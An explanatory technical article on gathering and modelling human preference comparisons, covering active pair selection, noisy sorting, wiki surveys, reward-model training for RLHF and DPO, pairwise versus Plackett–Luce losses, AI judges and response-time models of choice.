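The last two steps resolve much of the objection to Quicksort. An early mistake may have put an item in the wrong group, but the model is fitted to many answers, and that mistake is only one of them.

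One test of repeated sorting used 100 types of sushi and the preferences of 5,000 people who had each ranked ten of them. For each pair the program chose, it drew an answer at random from people who had ranked both, so the answers were real but had been collected beforehand. After about 1,000 comparisons, repeated sorting did as well as methods that calculate the most informative pair, and clearly better than choosing pairs at random. It chose 10,000 pairs in a fraction of a second, while the methods that calculate the most informative pair took several hours.

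A larger test used 6,120 animated images ranked by how well they expressed happiness. The researchers fitted scores to real votes and then simulated new answers. Repeated merge sort needed about half as many comparisons as choosing pairs at random to reach the same accuracy. The simulated answers followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the test did not measure how well sorting works when people's answers depart from that model.

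### Asking where an answer would teach the most

Asking people to compare A and B adds little information if A is already nearly certain to win. *Monte Carlo Sort for unreliable human comparisons* (2016) therefore looks for the comparison with the highest expected information. This is highest, at one bit, when both answers are equally likely, and falls to 0.47 bits when one answer has a 90% probability.

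But a 50–50 question is not always worth asking. A pair may be hard to predict because the program has little data on the two items, or because people find them equally good. In the second case, after a hundred votes, another would add almost no information.

Pfeiffer, Gao and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptive Polling for Information Aggregation*, get round this by calculating how much each possible answer would change the estimates. Their program starts by fitting Thurstone's model to all the answers so far, which gives a score for each item and a measure of its uncertainty. For every pair, it predicts the chance of each answer. It then refits the scores as if A had won and again as if B had won, and measures how far each result departs from the current estimates. The expected gain is

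gain(A, B) = P(A wins) × change if A wins + P(B wins) × change if B wins

The "change" is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The program gives the next worker the pair with the highest gain to compare, then recalculates the gains after the answer.

The researchers tested the method on Mechanical Turk with 12 pictures, each containing between 318 and 469 dots. Each worker saw one pair of pictures and chose the one with more dots, for 5 cents plus another 5 cents if they were right. The researchers ran six trials with active selection and six with random pairs, with 100 workers in each.

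Active selection reduced the uncertainty of the scores faster (*p* = .01) and gave more accurate estimates (*p* = .016), although accuracy varied widely between trials. In one trial that the paper shows in detail, the final order had only two neighbouring pairs reversed (381 and 383 dots, and 344 and 355 dots).

Workers gave fewer correct answers under active selection (*p* = .005) because the program asked harder questions. The employer saved an average of 10% on bonuses, but only because workers earned less for doing harder work. Volunteers may quit when the questions get harder. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) points out that the information a person provides depends on both how many questions they answer and how informative each one is. If a program asks only about close pairs, each answer may be more informative, but people may answer so few questions that the program learns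 less from each of them.

The calculation also becomes slow for long lists. In tests by Maystre and Grossglauser, a similar method took 0.3 seconds to choose a pair from 100 items and 40 seconds from 1,000. With 10,000 items, the researchers stopped it after ten hours. This approach is better suited to short lists with expensive answers, such as those from a medical specialist, than to large crowds, whose members would have to wait for their next question.

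### Correcting one mistake in a whole list

A program can show a complete order and let the person point out one mistake, instead of asking about a pair. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe (2017), in *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning*, study two kinds of correction. The person either marks two neighbouring items that are in the wrong order or moves an item up past several others. A click on a search result can count as the second kind, since someone who skips the first three results and clicks on the fourth has suggested that it belongs above them.

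A program can respond to a correction by swapping the two items and showing the list again. This amounts to bubble sort, and the number of rounds can grow with the square of the list's length. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe's program instead keeps track of all the orders consistent with the corrections so far. It proposes one near the middle of this set, chosen so that any correction rules out at least half of the remaining orders.

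Five summaries have 120 possible orders. If each correction removes at least half of the remaining orders, at most 60 are left after the first, then 30, 15, 7, 3 and 1, so six corrections are enough. For 100 items, the method needs at most 524 corrections, which is about the number of comparisons a good sorting algorithm needs. The next proposal may look very different from the last, which might confuse a person who expected the program to fix only the mistake they pointed out.

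The method also works if each correction is more likely to be right than wrong. For long lists, it needs nearly twice as many rounds when 90% of corrections are right as when all of them are, and more than eight times as many when 70% are.

These are mathematical results, and the researchers did not test the method on people. Counting rounds also leaves out much of the work, because finding a mistake can mean reading most of the list. The method therefore makes most sense when people would look through the list anyway, as with search results. A person may also accept the proposed order only because they have stopped looking for mistakes.

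Finding a suitable proposal can also be computationally hard. A program can do it reasonably quickly if all corrections are right, but Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe prove that when some are wrong, a key step is intractable in an extreme case. They leave open whether that step is feasible at ordinary error rates.

### Rating first and comparing afterwards

Marcus and colleagues combined cheap ratings with more accurate comparisons. Workers on Mechanical Turk sorted 40 squares by size, which let the researchers check the results against the true order.

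In each job of the comparison task, a worker put a group of squares in order. A group of five covers ten pairs, so 78 jobs could cover all 780 pairs, and at least five workers judged each pair. The majority answers gave a perfect order, with a Kendall's tau of 1. Groups of ten were just as accurate, but the crowd took more than an hour to finish them, compared with about 20 minutes for groups of five. With groups of 20, so few workers accepted the job at 1 cent that the researchers gave up after several hours.

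In the rating task, workers gave each square a score from 1 to 7, with ten other squares on the page for context. Each job covered five squares, so the task took only eight jobs, each done by five workers. The average tau was 0.78, which means about 89% of pairs were in the right order. Collecting ten ratings for each square instead of five hardly helped.

The hybrid method starts with the order from the ratings, then has workers compare squares that are close together in that order. Marcus and colleagues tried several ways of choosing which five squares to compare next:

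- *Random*: any five squares from the list.
- *Confidence*: five consecutive squares whose ratings overlap the most, which targets near-ties.
- *Sliding window*: five consecutive squares, then another five a fixed number of places further on, going round the list repeatedly.

The sliding window worked best when it moved six places at a time. It raised tau above 0.95 with fewer than 30 extra jobs, or fewer than 38 including the eight rating jobs, compared with 78 for the full comparison. It reached a perfect order with half as many jobs as the full comparison. The paper's summary gives a lower cost, less than a third of the full comparison's.

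Moving the window five places at a time worked poorly. Since 40 is a multiple of five, the program kept returning to the same groups, so a square could never move between them. Steps of six shifted the groups on each pass, so a badly misplaced square could travel along the list. Targeting near-ties also worked less well, because it corrected small mistakes but left some squares far from where they belonged. A low average rating can misplace an item by several places, and comparisons with close neighbours move it only a little at a time.

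The researchers also had workers sort 27 pictures, mostly of animals, by adult size, by how dangerous they were, and by how much they belonged on Saturn. There was no answer key, so they used the order from the comparisons as the standard. For size, the hybrid raised tau from 0.76 to 0.90 within 20 extra jobs. Ratings also matched comparisons reasonably well for danger, but not for Saturn. Workers agreed with each other much less on the Saturn question, though still more than they would have by chance. A sample of ten pictures was enough to show these differences, so a designer can run a small pilot to find out whether ratings will do, or whether people agree too little for one ranking to make sense.

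The paper's most striking savings come from a separate task, in which workers decided whether two photographs showed the same celebrity. Marcus and colleagues cut its cost from $67 to about $3 by first ruling out pairs that differed in features such as gender, and by putting several pairs into each job. In another test, which combined matching with sorting, the number of jobs fell from 1,116 to 77. Matching accounted for most of that drop, falling from 1,055 jobs to 66, while sorting fell from 61 to 11.

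### Comparing the methods for AI feedback

Developers who train AI systems on human preferences commonly have people compare randomly chosen pairs of outputs. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared this approach with several alternatives in simulations that used no human participants or real AI outputs. The program gave each of 100 imaginary items a true value drawn from a bell curve, then generated wins, losses and ties with a formula that made items with similar values harder to tell apart. Each method had to recover the true values from these results.

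*Swiss InfoGain* adapts the Swiss tournament used in chess, where players meet opponents with similar scores. It chooses pairs by multiplying the two items' chances of beating each other, a product that is highest when they are evenly matched. *Borda–Copeland* compares every pair equally often and counts the wins.

Swiss InfoGain did best over most of the range of comparison budgets. On average, it ran out of informative pairs and stopped after fewer than 2,500 comparisons. Borda–Copeland clearly overtook it only above 15,000 comparisons, or about three rounds of all 4,950 pairs. The usual method, random pairs with a Bradley–Terry model, needed more than 17,500 comparisons to beat Swiss InfoGain.

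The result for very small budgets is less clear. In one test, the paper says most methods used about 550 comparisons and reports that Swiss InfoGain beat a full round of 4,950 with a ninth of the data. But 550 comparisons give each item only 11 noisy results on average, so the paper's later figure of just under 2,500 seems more plausible. An ordinary Swiss tournament, which used about 500, also beat the usual method.

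At small budgets, the usual method may have been at a disadvantage because the program adjusted its Bradley–Terry scores in only 20 small steps, possibly too few to reach the best fit. At large budgets, Borda–Copeland's advantage probably comes from its even coverage, because counting wins gives the same order as Bradley–Terry on balanced data.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos also tried a version of repeated Quicksort, which did much worse than the other methods. This seems to contradict Maystre and Grossglauser, but they fitted one model to all the answers, while Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos gave the items Borda scores after each sort.

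The simulations support choosing pairs actively when answers are scarce, but they assume that everyone shares the same values and makes the same kind of mistakes. They also measure how well a method recovers the values of 100 fixed items. A reward model has to score outputs that nobody has compared, so the best questions for training one may be different.

### Finding only the best items

Someone who only wants to publish the best summary can save many more comparisons. With reliable answers, a knockout tournament finds the best of 100 items in 99 comparisons. The second-best item must have lost directly to the winner, so finding it takes at most six more. If workers instead pick the best item from each group of five, they can find the winner in 25 jobs, with 20 in the first round, four in the second and one in the third.

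A knockout tournament is unreliable when people make mistakes. Even if the best item has a 90% chance of winning each comparison, it has only a 48% chance of winning seven in a row. Safer methods let an item lose a few times before dropping it and spend most of the remaining questions on the strongest candidates.

*Offline Evaluation via Human Preference Judgments* (Yan, 2022) treats this search as a *dueling bandits* problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses two options to compare and tries to find the best one with few comparisons. The aim was to test search engines, which now often return so many good results that ordinary relevance grades hardly distinguish one engine from another. Evaluators can still compare how high each engine ranks the best result. For the question "Who is Jaffe?", for example, there were 92 candidate passages, including clear biographies of two different actors.

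Many bandit algorithms were designed for automatic feedback such as clicks, and some of their assumptions fail with human judges. Two passages may seem equally good, so the algorithm has to handle ties. Repeating a comparison is also expensive, because each independent judgment needs a new person. Yan simulated several algorithms under these conditions and chose a tournament-like method. Yan and colleagues used a modified version to collect more than 10,000 judgments from crowd workers.

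A top-item search is efficient, but it provides little information about the rest of the list. A passage that lost early has too few comparisons to tell whether it belongs in 30th place or 80th. A designer who may later need the full ranking should keep collecting comparisons after the top-item search.

### Letting people add items

So far, the list of items has been fixed. Salganik and Levy created *wiki surveys*, in which participants vote on pairs of ideas and can add their own for others to vote on. Their website, All Our Ideas, lets people answer as many questions as they like and skip a pair by choosing "I can't decide".

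In October 2010, the New York City Mayor's Office used the site to ask for ideas for "a greener, greater New York City". The list started with 25 ideas. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and submitted 464 more ideas. The office approved 244 of these, leaving out duplicates and ideas it considered inappropriate, which brought the list to 269.

Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from participants. The top one was to protect the city's drinking water by banning fracking (a method of extracting oil and gas) in its watershed. Officials said they would have used more general language about protecting the watershed. In a similar survey on education by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), seven of the top ten ideas came from participants.

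In both surveys, the participants' ideas scored lower on average than the original ones, but there were many more of them and their scores varied more, so more of them ended up at the top. The participants were not a random sample of New Yorkers, so the ranking shows what those who took part preferred.

A growing list makes choosing pairs harder. The 269 ideas form 36,046 pairs, which is more than the number of responses. An idea added in the last week has also had little time to collect votes. If the website drew every pair with equal probability, the original ideas would end up with the most votes and the new ones with the fewest. To correct for this, it uses a catch-up rule that gives each pair a weight of 1/(*v* + 1), where *v* is the number of votes the pair already has. A pair with no votes is five times as likely to appear as one with four. A cap stops any pair from appearing too often.

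Even with this rule, most people never see most of the ideas. Salganik and Levy estimate the missing preferences with a version of Thurstone's model that gives each person their own set of idea scores. Where a person has given few answers, the model draws on other people's. An idea's final score is its estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen idea for a randomly chosen participant.

### What active selection can distort

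When earlier answers determine later questions, the set of comparisons is no longer balanced. In a Swiss tournament, items mainly meet others of similar strength, so their win rates all drift towards 50%. A designer should therefore rank the items with a model such as Bradley–Terry rather than by win rate.

If the program chooses pairs using only the recorded answers, the usual maximum likelihood calculation remains valid, because the choice of a pair adds no information about the scores beyond what those answers contain. But this holds only if the model is right, and scores based on only a few answers can still be badly off.

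Early bad luck is a particular problem when a program drops weak items. An item that would win 60% of its comparisons in the long run still has a 6.4% chance of losing its first three. If the program drops it then, its low score remains, because nobody will vote on it again. An item that wins its first three by luck gets more comparisons, which will usually correct its score. Giving every item a minimum number of comparisons reduces this problem, as does a catch-up rule like the one in wiki surveys.

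A program can also ask about a few pairs too often. In the sushi test, Maystre and Grossglauser tried *uncertainty sampling*, which always asks about the two items with the closest estimated scores. It did well at first, but fell behind as it asked more and more about a small set of pairs that were almost impossible to separate. With the animated images, a simplified version that compared each item only with its nearest neighbours had more than five times the error of random pairs after a million comparisons. Repeated sorting avoids this problem because every run includes every item and starts over.

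Pairs that are never compared are a harder problem. Once a sorting program has learned that people prefer A to B and B to C, it may never ask about A and C, so it would miss a circle in which people also prefer C to A. More answers about the same pairs won't reveal the circle, and a model fitted to them will also put A above C. A designer can check for this by setting aside perhaps a tenth of the questions for random pairs, leaving those answers out of the fit, and testing how well the model's scores predict them.

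## How do human rankings train an AI system?

The methods described so far give scores to items that people have already compared. A chatbot keeps writing new answers, so its developers need scores for text that nobody has ranked. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they use people's rankings to train a *reward model*, which scores an answer to a prompt by predicting how much people would like it. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score well.

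OpenAI followed this procedure to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with GPT-3, a language model that could continue almost any text but often failed to do what users asked. They hired about 40 contractors, first to write example answers for the model to imitate and then to rank the answers it produced.

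### What the labellers did

A labeller saw a prompt, such as a request to summarise a news article, and several answers to it. She first scored each answer separately from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. She then placed all the answers in columns that ran from best to worst. The researchers encouraged labellers to give answers of similar quality the same rank.

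Ouyang and colleagues had people rank four to nine answers at a time to collect comparisons faster than they could with pairs. They split each ranking into all its possible pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The training data contained about 33,000 prompts and roughly ten times as many pairs.

This step discarded some of the labellers' input. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties, so rating two answers equally good had the same effect as not comparing them. The reward model's loss also did not use the scores from 1 to 7.

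The instructions also affected what the rankings measured. Labellers had to put helpfulness to the user first when they ranked answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. A helpful answer to a dangerous request could therefore rank high in training and low in the final evaluation. The reward model learned only from the training rankings.

### From pairs to a reward model

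The reward model was itself a language model, with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Ouyang and colleagues replaced its last layer so that it produced a single score instead of predicting the next word. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, call this score *r*(*x*, *y*). The Bradley–Terry model then turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B))

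Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*), the function that converts log-odds into a probability. The loss for one ranking is the average over its pairs:

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ(*r*(*x*, winner) − *r*(*x*, loser))

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is 73%. The loss for this pair is 0.31 if she preferred A and 1.31 if she preferred B. Training adjusts the network's parameters to minimize the average loss.

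This is the same maximum likelihood calculation that researchers use to rank a fixed list, except that the network calculates every score from the text instead of each item having a separate score. A comparison between two answers therefore also changes the scores of other answers, and the reward model can score an answer that no labeller has seen.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score would not change it, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores until the labellers' example answers averaged zero. Scores for different prompts are still hard to compare, because no labeller compared answers across prompts. An answer that scores 2 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another.

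### Why pairs from one ranking stay together

A training program works through its data in batches and adjusts the network after each one. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs together. But each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the program trained the network on the same text up to eight times in a single pass through the data. The network *overfitted*, meaning it fit the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones.

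They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a ranking in the same batch. For a ranking of nine, the network scores each answer once, and the program compares the scores in all 36 pairs before adjusting the network. This also saves a great deal of computation, since handling the 36 pairs separately would mean scoring 72 answers. A batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs.

The loss is averaged over the pairs within each ranking, so every ranking has the same weight, whatever its length. A ranking of four items has 6 pairs and a ranking of nine has 36, so each pair from the shorter ranking counts six times as much.

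Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predicted the preferences of people outside the training data. They divided the labellers into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time, leaving out a different group each time. The models predicted the preferences of labellers in the four training groups 72% of the time, and of labellers in the fifth group 70% of the time. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice would have.

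### From scores to behaviour

In the next stage, the program gives the chatbot a prompt, the chatbot writes an answer, and the reward model scores it, with no further ranking by people. An algorithm called *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) then adjusts the chatbot so that answers with high scores become more likely. InstructGPT went through 256,000 rounds of this process, using about 31,000 different prompts.

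The chatbot does not receive the full score. The program subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model that had learned only from the human-written examples:

reward = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the chatbot now gives this answer, π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the earlier model would have given it, and β sets the size of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02. If the chatbot has become 1,000 times as likely to give an answer, the penalty is about 0.14 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that scores 0.14 points higher than another wins only about 53% of comparisons between them, so even a small improvement in the score can outweigh the penalty for a large change in behaviour.

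The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those people have ranked. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) constructs a case with four possible answers. It proves that, without a penalty, always choosing the answer with the highest estimated score gives a result that is on average at least 0.1 points below the best possible, however many comparisons there are. This happens because the estimated scores of answers that appear too rarely in the data are mostly noise, so one of those answers can get the highest score by chance.

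In the same case, a cautious method that marks down poorly covered answers gets closer to the best result as the data grow. Zhu and colleagues think the penalty in InstructGPT serves a similar purpose.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Some of the improvement came from the human-written examples used before any ranking took place, and adding the rankings improved the answers further.

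### Training without a separate reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses the same pairs to train the chatbot directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the aim of RLHF, which is a high reward with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For any reward, a formula gives the probabilities of the ideal chatbot. Read backwards, the formula gives the reward for which a particular chatbot would be ideal:

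*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is very expensive to calculate, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it disappears when Bradley–Terry takes the difference between their rewards. What remains is a loss that contains only the chatbot's own probabilities:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(winner) / π₀(winner)] − β log [π(loser) / π₀(loser)])

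Training lowers this loss by making the preferred answer more likely than it was under the original model, and the rejected answer less likely. Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred answer has become ten times as likely, and the rejected answer has become a tenth as likely. The implied rewards are then 0.23 and −0.23, which correspond to a 61% chance that a labeller prefers the first answer. Training adjusts the chatbot more for pairs it still ranks in the wrong order than for pairs it already ranks correctly.

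DPO does not require training a reward model or generating new answers during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that it matched or outperformed PPO at summarising text and at single-turn dialogue. DPO still assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, but replacing that model with Plackett–Luce allows it to learn from whole rankings.

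### Splitting a ranking or fitting it whole

The Plackett–Luce loss treats a ranking as a series of choices instead of a collection of pairs. Suppose a labeller ranks three answers in the order A, B, C, and the reward model gives them scores of 1.10, 0.69 and 0, which are the logarithms of the weights 3, 2 and 1. The two losses are as follows.

| Loss | Choice | Probability | −log |
|---|---|---|---|
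| Pairwise | A over B | 3/5 | 0.51 |
| | A over C | 3/4 | 0.29 |
| | B over C | 2/3 | 0.41 |
| | **Average** | | **0.40** |
| Plackett–Luce | A first of three | 3/6 | 0.69 |
| | B first of the remaining two | 2/3 | 0.41 |
| | **Total** | | **1.10** |

The sizes of the two losses are not comparable, because one is an average and the other a total. Each loss matters for how it would change the scores. In this example, both would raise A's score, lower C's and leave B's almost unchanged.

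The pairwise loss and Plackett–Luce differ because the pairwise loss treats the three comparisons as independent. Multiplying their probabilities gives 0.30, while the probability of the ranking under Plackett–Luce is 0.33. Independent comparisons would form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, 20% of the time, so the pairwise loss assigns some probability to results that a ranked list cannot contain.

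A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, but many of them follow from the others, so the ranking holds only about 18.5 bits of information, roughly half of what 36 independent and evenly matched comparisons would provide. If a labeller misreads the best answer and puts it last, that one mistake makes all eight pairs that contain it wrong.

Zhu and colleagues proved that this double counting need not distort the reward model. If people rank according to Plackett–Luce and the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the text, both methods approach the correct scores as the amount of data grows. Fitting the whole ranking gives less variable estimates in large samples, so it needs fewer rankings for the same accuracy.

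The saving is modest when the answers are about equally good. The formulas of Zhu and colleagues imply that splitting rankings into pairs then requires about 4% more rankings with three answers each, 6% more with four and 14% more with nine. In their simulations, with up to 500 artificial rankings, fitting the whole ranking also gave smaller errors than splitting it, and the difference was larger with nine items than with four.

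These results depend on people ranking as the model assumes, and not everyone does. Splitting rankings into pairs also makes ties easier to handle, because the program can drop a tied pair and keep the others, while the basic Plackett–Luce formula doesn't allow ties.

### A test with rankings from an AI model

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, August 2026) compared the two losses in training a simulated robot arm. The rankings came from GPT-5.6 Luna, a *vision-language model* that can interpret images, rather than from people. It ranked sets of three, four or five pictures of the robot at work by how close the robot was to finishing its task. In each round of training, the program used four of these rankings to update a reward model, either fitting each one whole or splitting it into pairs.

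The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the trained robot succeeded, averaged over five training runs for each setting.

| Pictures per ranking | Open drawer: whole | Open drawer: split | Close door: whole | Close door: split | Press button: whole | Press button: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74 | 83 | 40 | 44 | 22 | 36 |
| 4 | 86 | 84 | 48 | 52 | 41 | 45 |
| 5 | 81 | 89 | 54 | 47 | 26 | 7 |

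Averaged over all nine settings, the success rate was 52% for whole rankings and 54% for split ones. Robots trained on single pairs, which gave the program less information in each round, averaged 55%.

The experiment gives no good reason to prefer either loss. Katkuri and colleagues cite the button task with five pictures as evidence that keeping the ranking whole can help, but the difference there, 26% against 7%, had a *p*-value of .045 before correction for multiple tests and .405 afterwards. With nine independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result below .05 about 37% of the time.

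Results varied too widely from run to run for the comparison to detect a small advantage. Robots trained with either loss also did far worse than a reference run that the paper calls the oracle, which closed the door every time and pressed the button in 88% of attempts. Something other than the choice of loss was limiting the robots' performance in those two tasks.

Katkuri and colleagues also describe work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who showed in theory that longer rankings can make learning more efficient under Plackett–Luce, but in practice got better results with less computation by splitting the rankings into pairs.

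None of this evidence shows a gain with human rankings. Zhu and colleagues used artificial data, Katkuri and colleagues used an AI judge, and Ouyang and colleagues report only the split version for InstructGPT. A direct test would train two reward models on the same human rankings, one with each loss, and compare how well they predict the choices of people who supplied none of the data. The test would have to be large, because differences between training runs could easily hide an advantage of 4% to 14% in the number of rankings.

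### Volunteers and a voting rule

Preference data are expensive, and companies often keep them private. OpenAssistant was an attempt to build a public alternative with volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages, along with 461,292 quality ratings.

Volunteers took turns writing prompts, answering them as if they were the assistant, and rating messages on five-point scales for qualities such as creativity and politeness. In the ranking task, a volunteer saw two or more replies to the same message and put them in order of preference. People had written most of these replies, since only about 5% of all messages in the collection came from machines.

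Several volunteers could rank the same replies, and Kilcher and colleagues merged their rankings before releasing them. They used a variant of *ranked pairs*, a voting rule devised by Nicolaus Tideman. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) sets out the basic rule:

1. For each pair of items, work out which one more voters prefer and by what margin.
2. Sort the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest.
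3. Go down the list and accept each result, unless it would complete a circle with those already accepted.

Suppose nine volunteers rank three replies. Four submit A, B, C, three submit B, C, A, and two submit C, A, B. B beats C by 7 to 2, A beats B by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The rule accepts the first two results, which together place A above C. It rejects the third because it would place C above A, so the merged ranking is A, B, C.

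A merged ranking is convenient for training, but it doesn't show how close the votes were. If a developer splits this one into pairs, the reward model learns to score A above C, although five of the nine volunteers preferred C. The 7–2 and 6–3 results also get the same weight. Training on all nine rankings would keep those differences, since the votes on both sides of a pair would affect the scores.

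The project's incentives may also have influenced the data. Volunteers earned points and places on a leaderboard, and part of the reward for writing a reply depended on how highly others ranked it. This encourages people to write carefully, but also to write what they expect other volunteers to like.

Another problem is that a reward model trained on human-written replies has to score machine-written answers during RLHF, and these may contain kinds of error that people seldom make. InstructGPT's labellers ranked the model's own answers, so the training data were closer to what the reward model would later score.

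### What developers collect now

Recent research still relies heavily on pairs, even where longer lists are available. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* that most methods for training image generators on stored preference data reduce the data to pairs of one preferred and one rejected image. Yet some of these data sets, including Pick-a-Pic, contain several images for the same prompt. Katkuri and colleagues found the same in robotics, where AI judges had mostly compared two pictures at a time although they could rank more.

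Work on language models still uses rankings. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) describes annotators ranking a model's responses to a prompt as part of its later training, and calls Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models pervasive at that stage. But we can infer little from the popularity of these statistical models about how people entered their judgments. A pair in a training file may come from a single choice between two responses, a graded judgment such as "slightly better", a pick of the best of several, or a full ranking that a program later split into pairs.

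AI systems now supply some of the judgments that people used to make, and they do so in several ways:

- **Comparing or ranking.** In *Are You Sure?* (2024), an AI judge writes a brief assessment of each answer and then ranks them all, using an equals sign for ties.
- **Scoring.** Wang and colleagues have a reward model score all the images for a prompt, then train the image generator on the whole list of scores, including the sizes of the gaps.
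- **Building the ranking in advance.** *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) trains a model with the Plackett–Luce form of DPO on generated sequences of captions.

People can still influence the result when an AI does the judging. Rafailov and colleagues describe how developers can write down the standards an AI judge should apply, such as what counts as harmless. A reward model trained on human choices also applies what it learned from them when it scores new examples. But nobody checks each new comparison, so a mistake in the written standards or the reward model can affect thousands of judgments.

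AI judges also change the case for long lists, because they can rank several answers in a single request, thousands of times, without tiring as people do. To reduce the number of requests in the drawer task, Katkuri and colleagues tested a version that asked for only one ranking of three pictures per round. It took 182 requests, compared with 728 for the pairwise method and 1,456 for a pairwise method that also asked for a written analysis. Average success was 49%, compared with 89% and 92% for the two pairwise methods. With only five runs of each method, these differences were not statistically significant, but so far they give little support for cutting the number of requests.

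It is harder to say how much of the judging has passed from people to machines. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), lists eleven works that learn from human preferences and three that learn from preferences generated by AI. These counts do not measure each source's share of the judging, because they cover only selected papers, many of them several years old, and a single project with an AI judge can produce more comparisons than a large team of labellers. Working out the balance at the leading laboratories would require the number of comparisons from each source, the format in which people gave theirs, and the stage of training that used them, which research papers on training methods do not provide.

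## What do hesitation, ties and contradictions reveal?

Suppose two labellers choose summary A over summary B. One clicks at once, and the other wavers for half a minute and nearly picks B. A reward model trained on pairwise choices gets the same data from both, because a choice alone shows which summary someone prefers, but not how strongly. Interfaces can often also record how long people took, whether they called the pair a tie, and whether they gave the same answer when asked again.

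### A model of choice and time

Psychologists commonly use the *drift-diffusion model* to relate the strength of a preference to the time taken to choose. While someone compares A and B, evidence builds up in a noisy running total that starts at zero. The person chooses A if the total reaches +*a* and B if it reaches −*a*. The *drift*, *v*, is the total's average rate of change and represents the strength of the preference. It is positive if the person prefers A and negative if they prefer B. The boundary, *a*, represents caution, since a person with a higher boundary waits for more evidence.

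With one unit of noise per unit of time, the model gives two formulas:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2*av*))

mean time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens out at both ends. If *v* is zero, the mean time is *a*². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 2*av* between the latent scores. The drift-diffusion model therefore makes the same predictions about choices as Bradley–Terry, and also predicts how long they take.

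The table compares a weak and a strong preference in a person with *a* = 1. Each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1.

| | *v* = 0.2 | *v* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing A | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| Average choice | 0.197 | 0.964 |
| Mean time | 0.987 | 0.482 |
| Average choice ÷ mean time | 0.2 | 2 |

The last row recovers the drift exactly. The average choice is P(A) − P(B), which equals tanh(*av*). Dividing it by the mean time cancels the tanh and leaves *v*/*a*.

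Response time is most useful when the preference is strong. If *v* increases from 2 to 3, the chance of choosing A rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%, and a researcher would need hundreds of answers to notice. Over the same range, the mean response time falls by nearly a third. But the division gives *v*/*a*, not *v*, so a person who waits for twice as much evidence appears to have a preference half as strong.

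### Learning from one timed answer per pair

These averages require many answers to the same question, while preference data sets often contain each pair only once. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, get round this by training models that generalise from one pair to another. They first fit a rough reward model to the choices alone, along with a second model that predicts the average response time for each pair. They then fit the final reward model with this loss:

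loss = [*y* − (*T* − *t*) × *r*₀ − *r* × *t*]²

Here *y* is the choice (+1 or −1), *T* is the actual time, *t* is the predicted time, *r*₀ is the rough estimate of the reward difference and *r* is the final estimate. Without the middle term, minimizing the loss would find the *r* that makes *r* × *t* match the choices, and any error in the predicted time would distort the reward. The middle term corrects for this by making the loss *Neyman-orthogonal*, which means that small errors in *t* and *r*₀ have almost no effect on the result.

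The paper guarantees that, with enough data and reasonable first estimates, the method becomes as accurate as it would be with the true average time for every pair. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the variance of the usual choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the variance of the new estimate grows roughly in proportion to their size.

The gain depends on the pair. For a single pair that people answer many times, with *a* = 1, the paper's formulas imply that choices alone need almost seven times as many answers as choices with timing when *v* is 2, but only 3% more when *v* is 0.2. Timing therefore adds little on close pairs, which active selection tends to pick.

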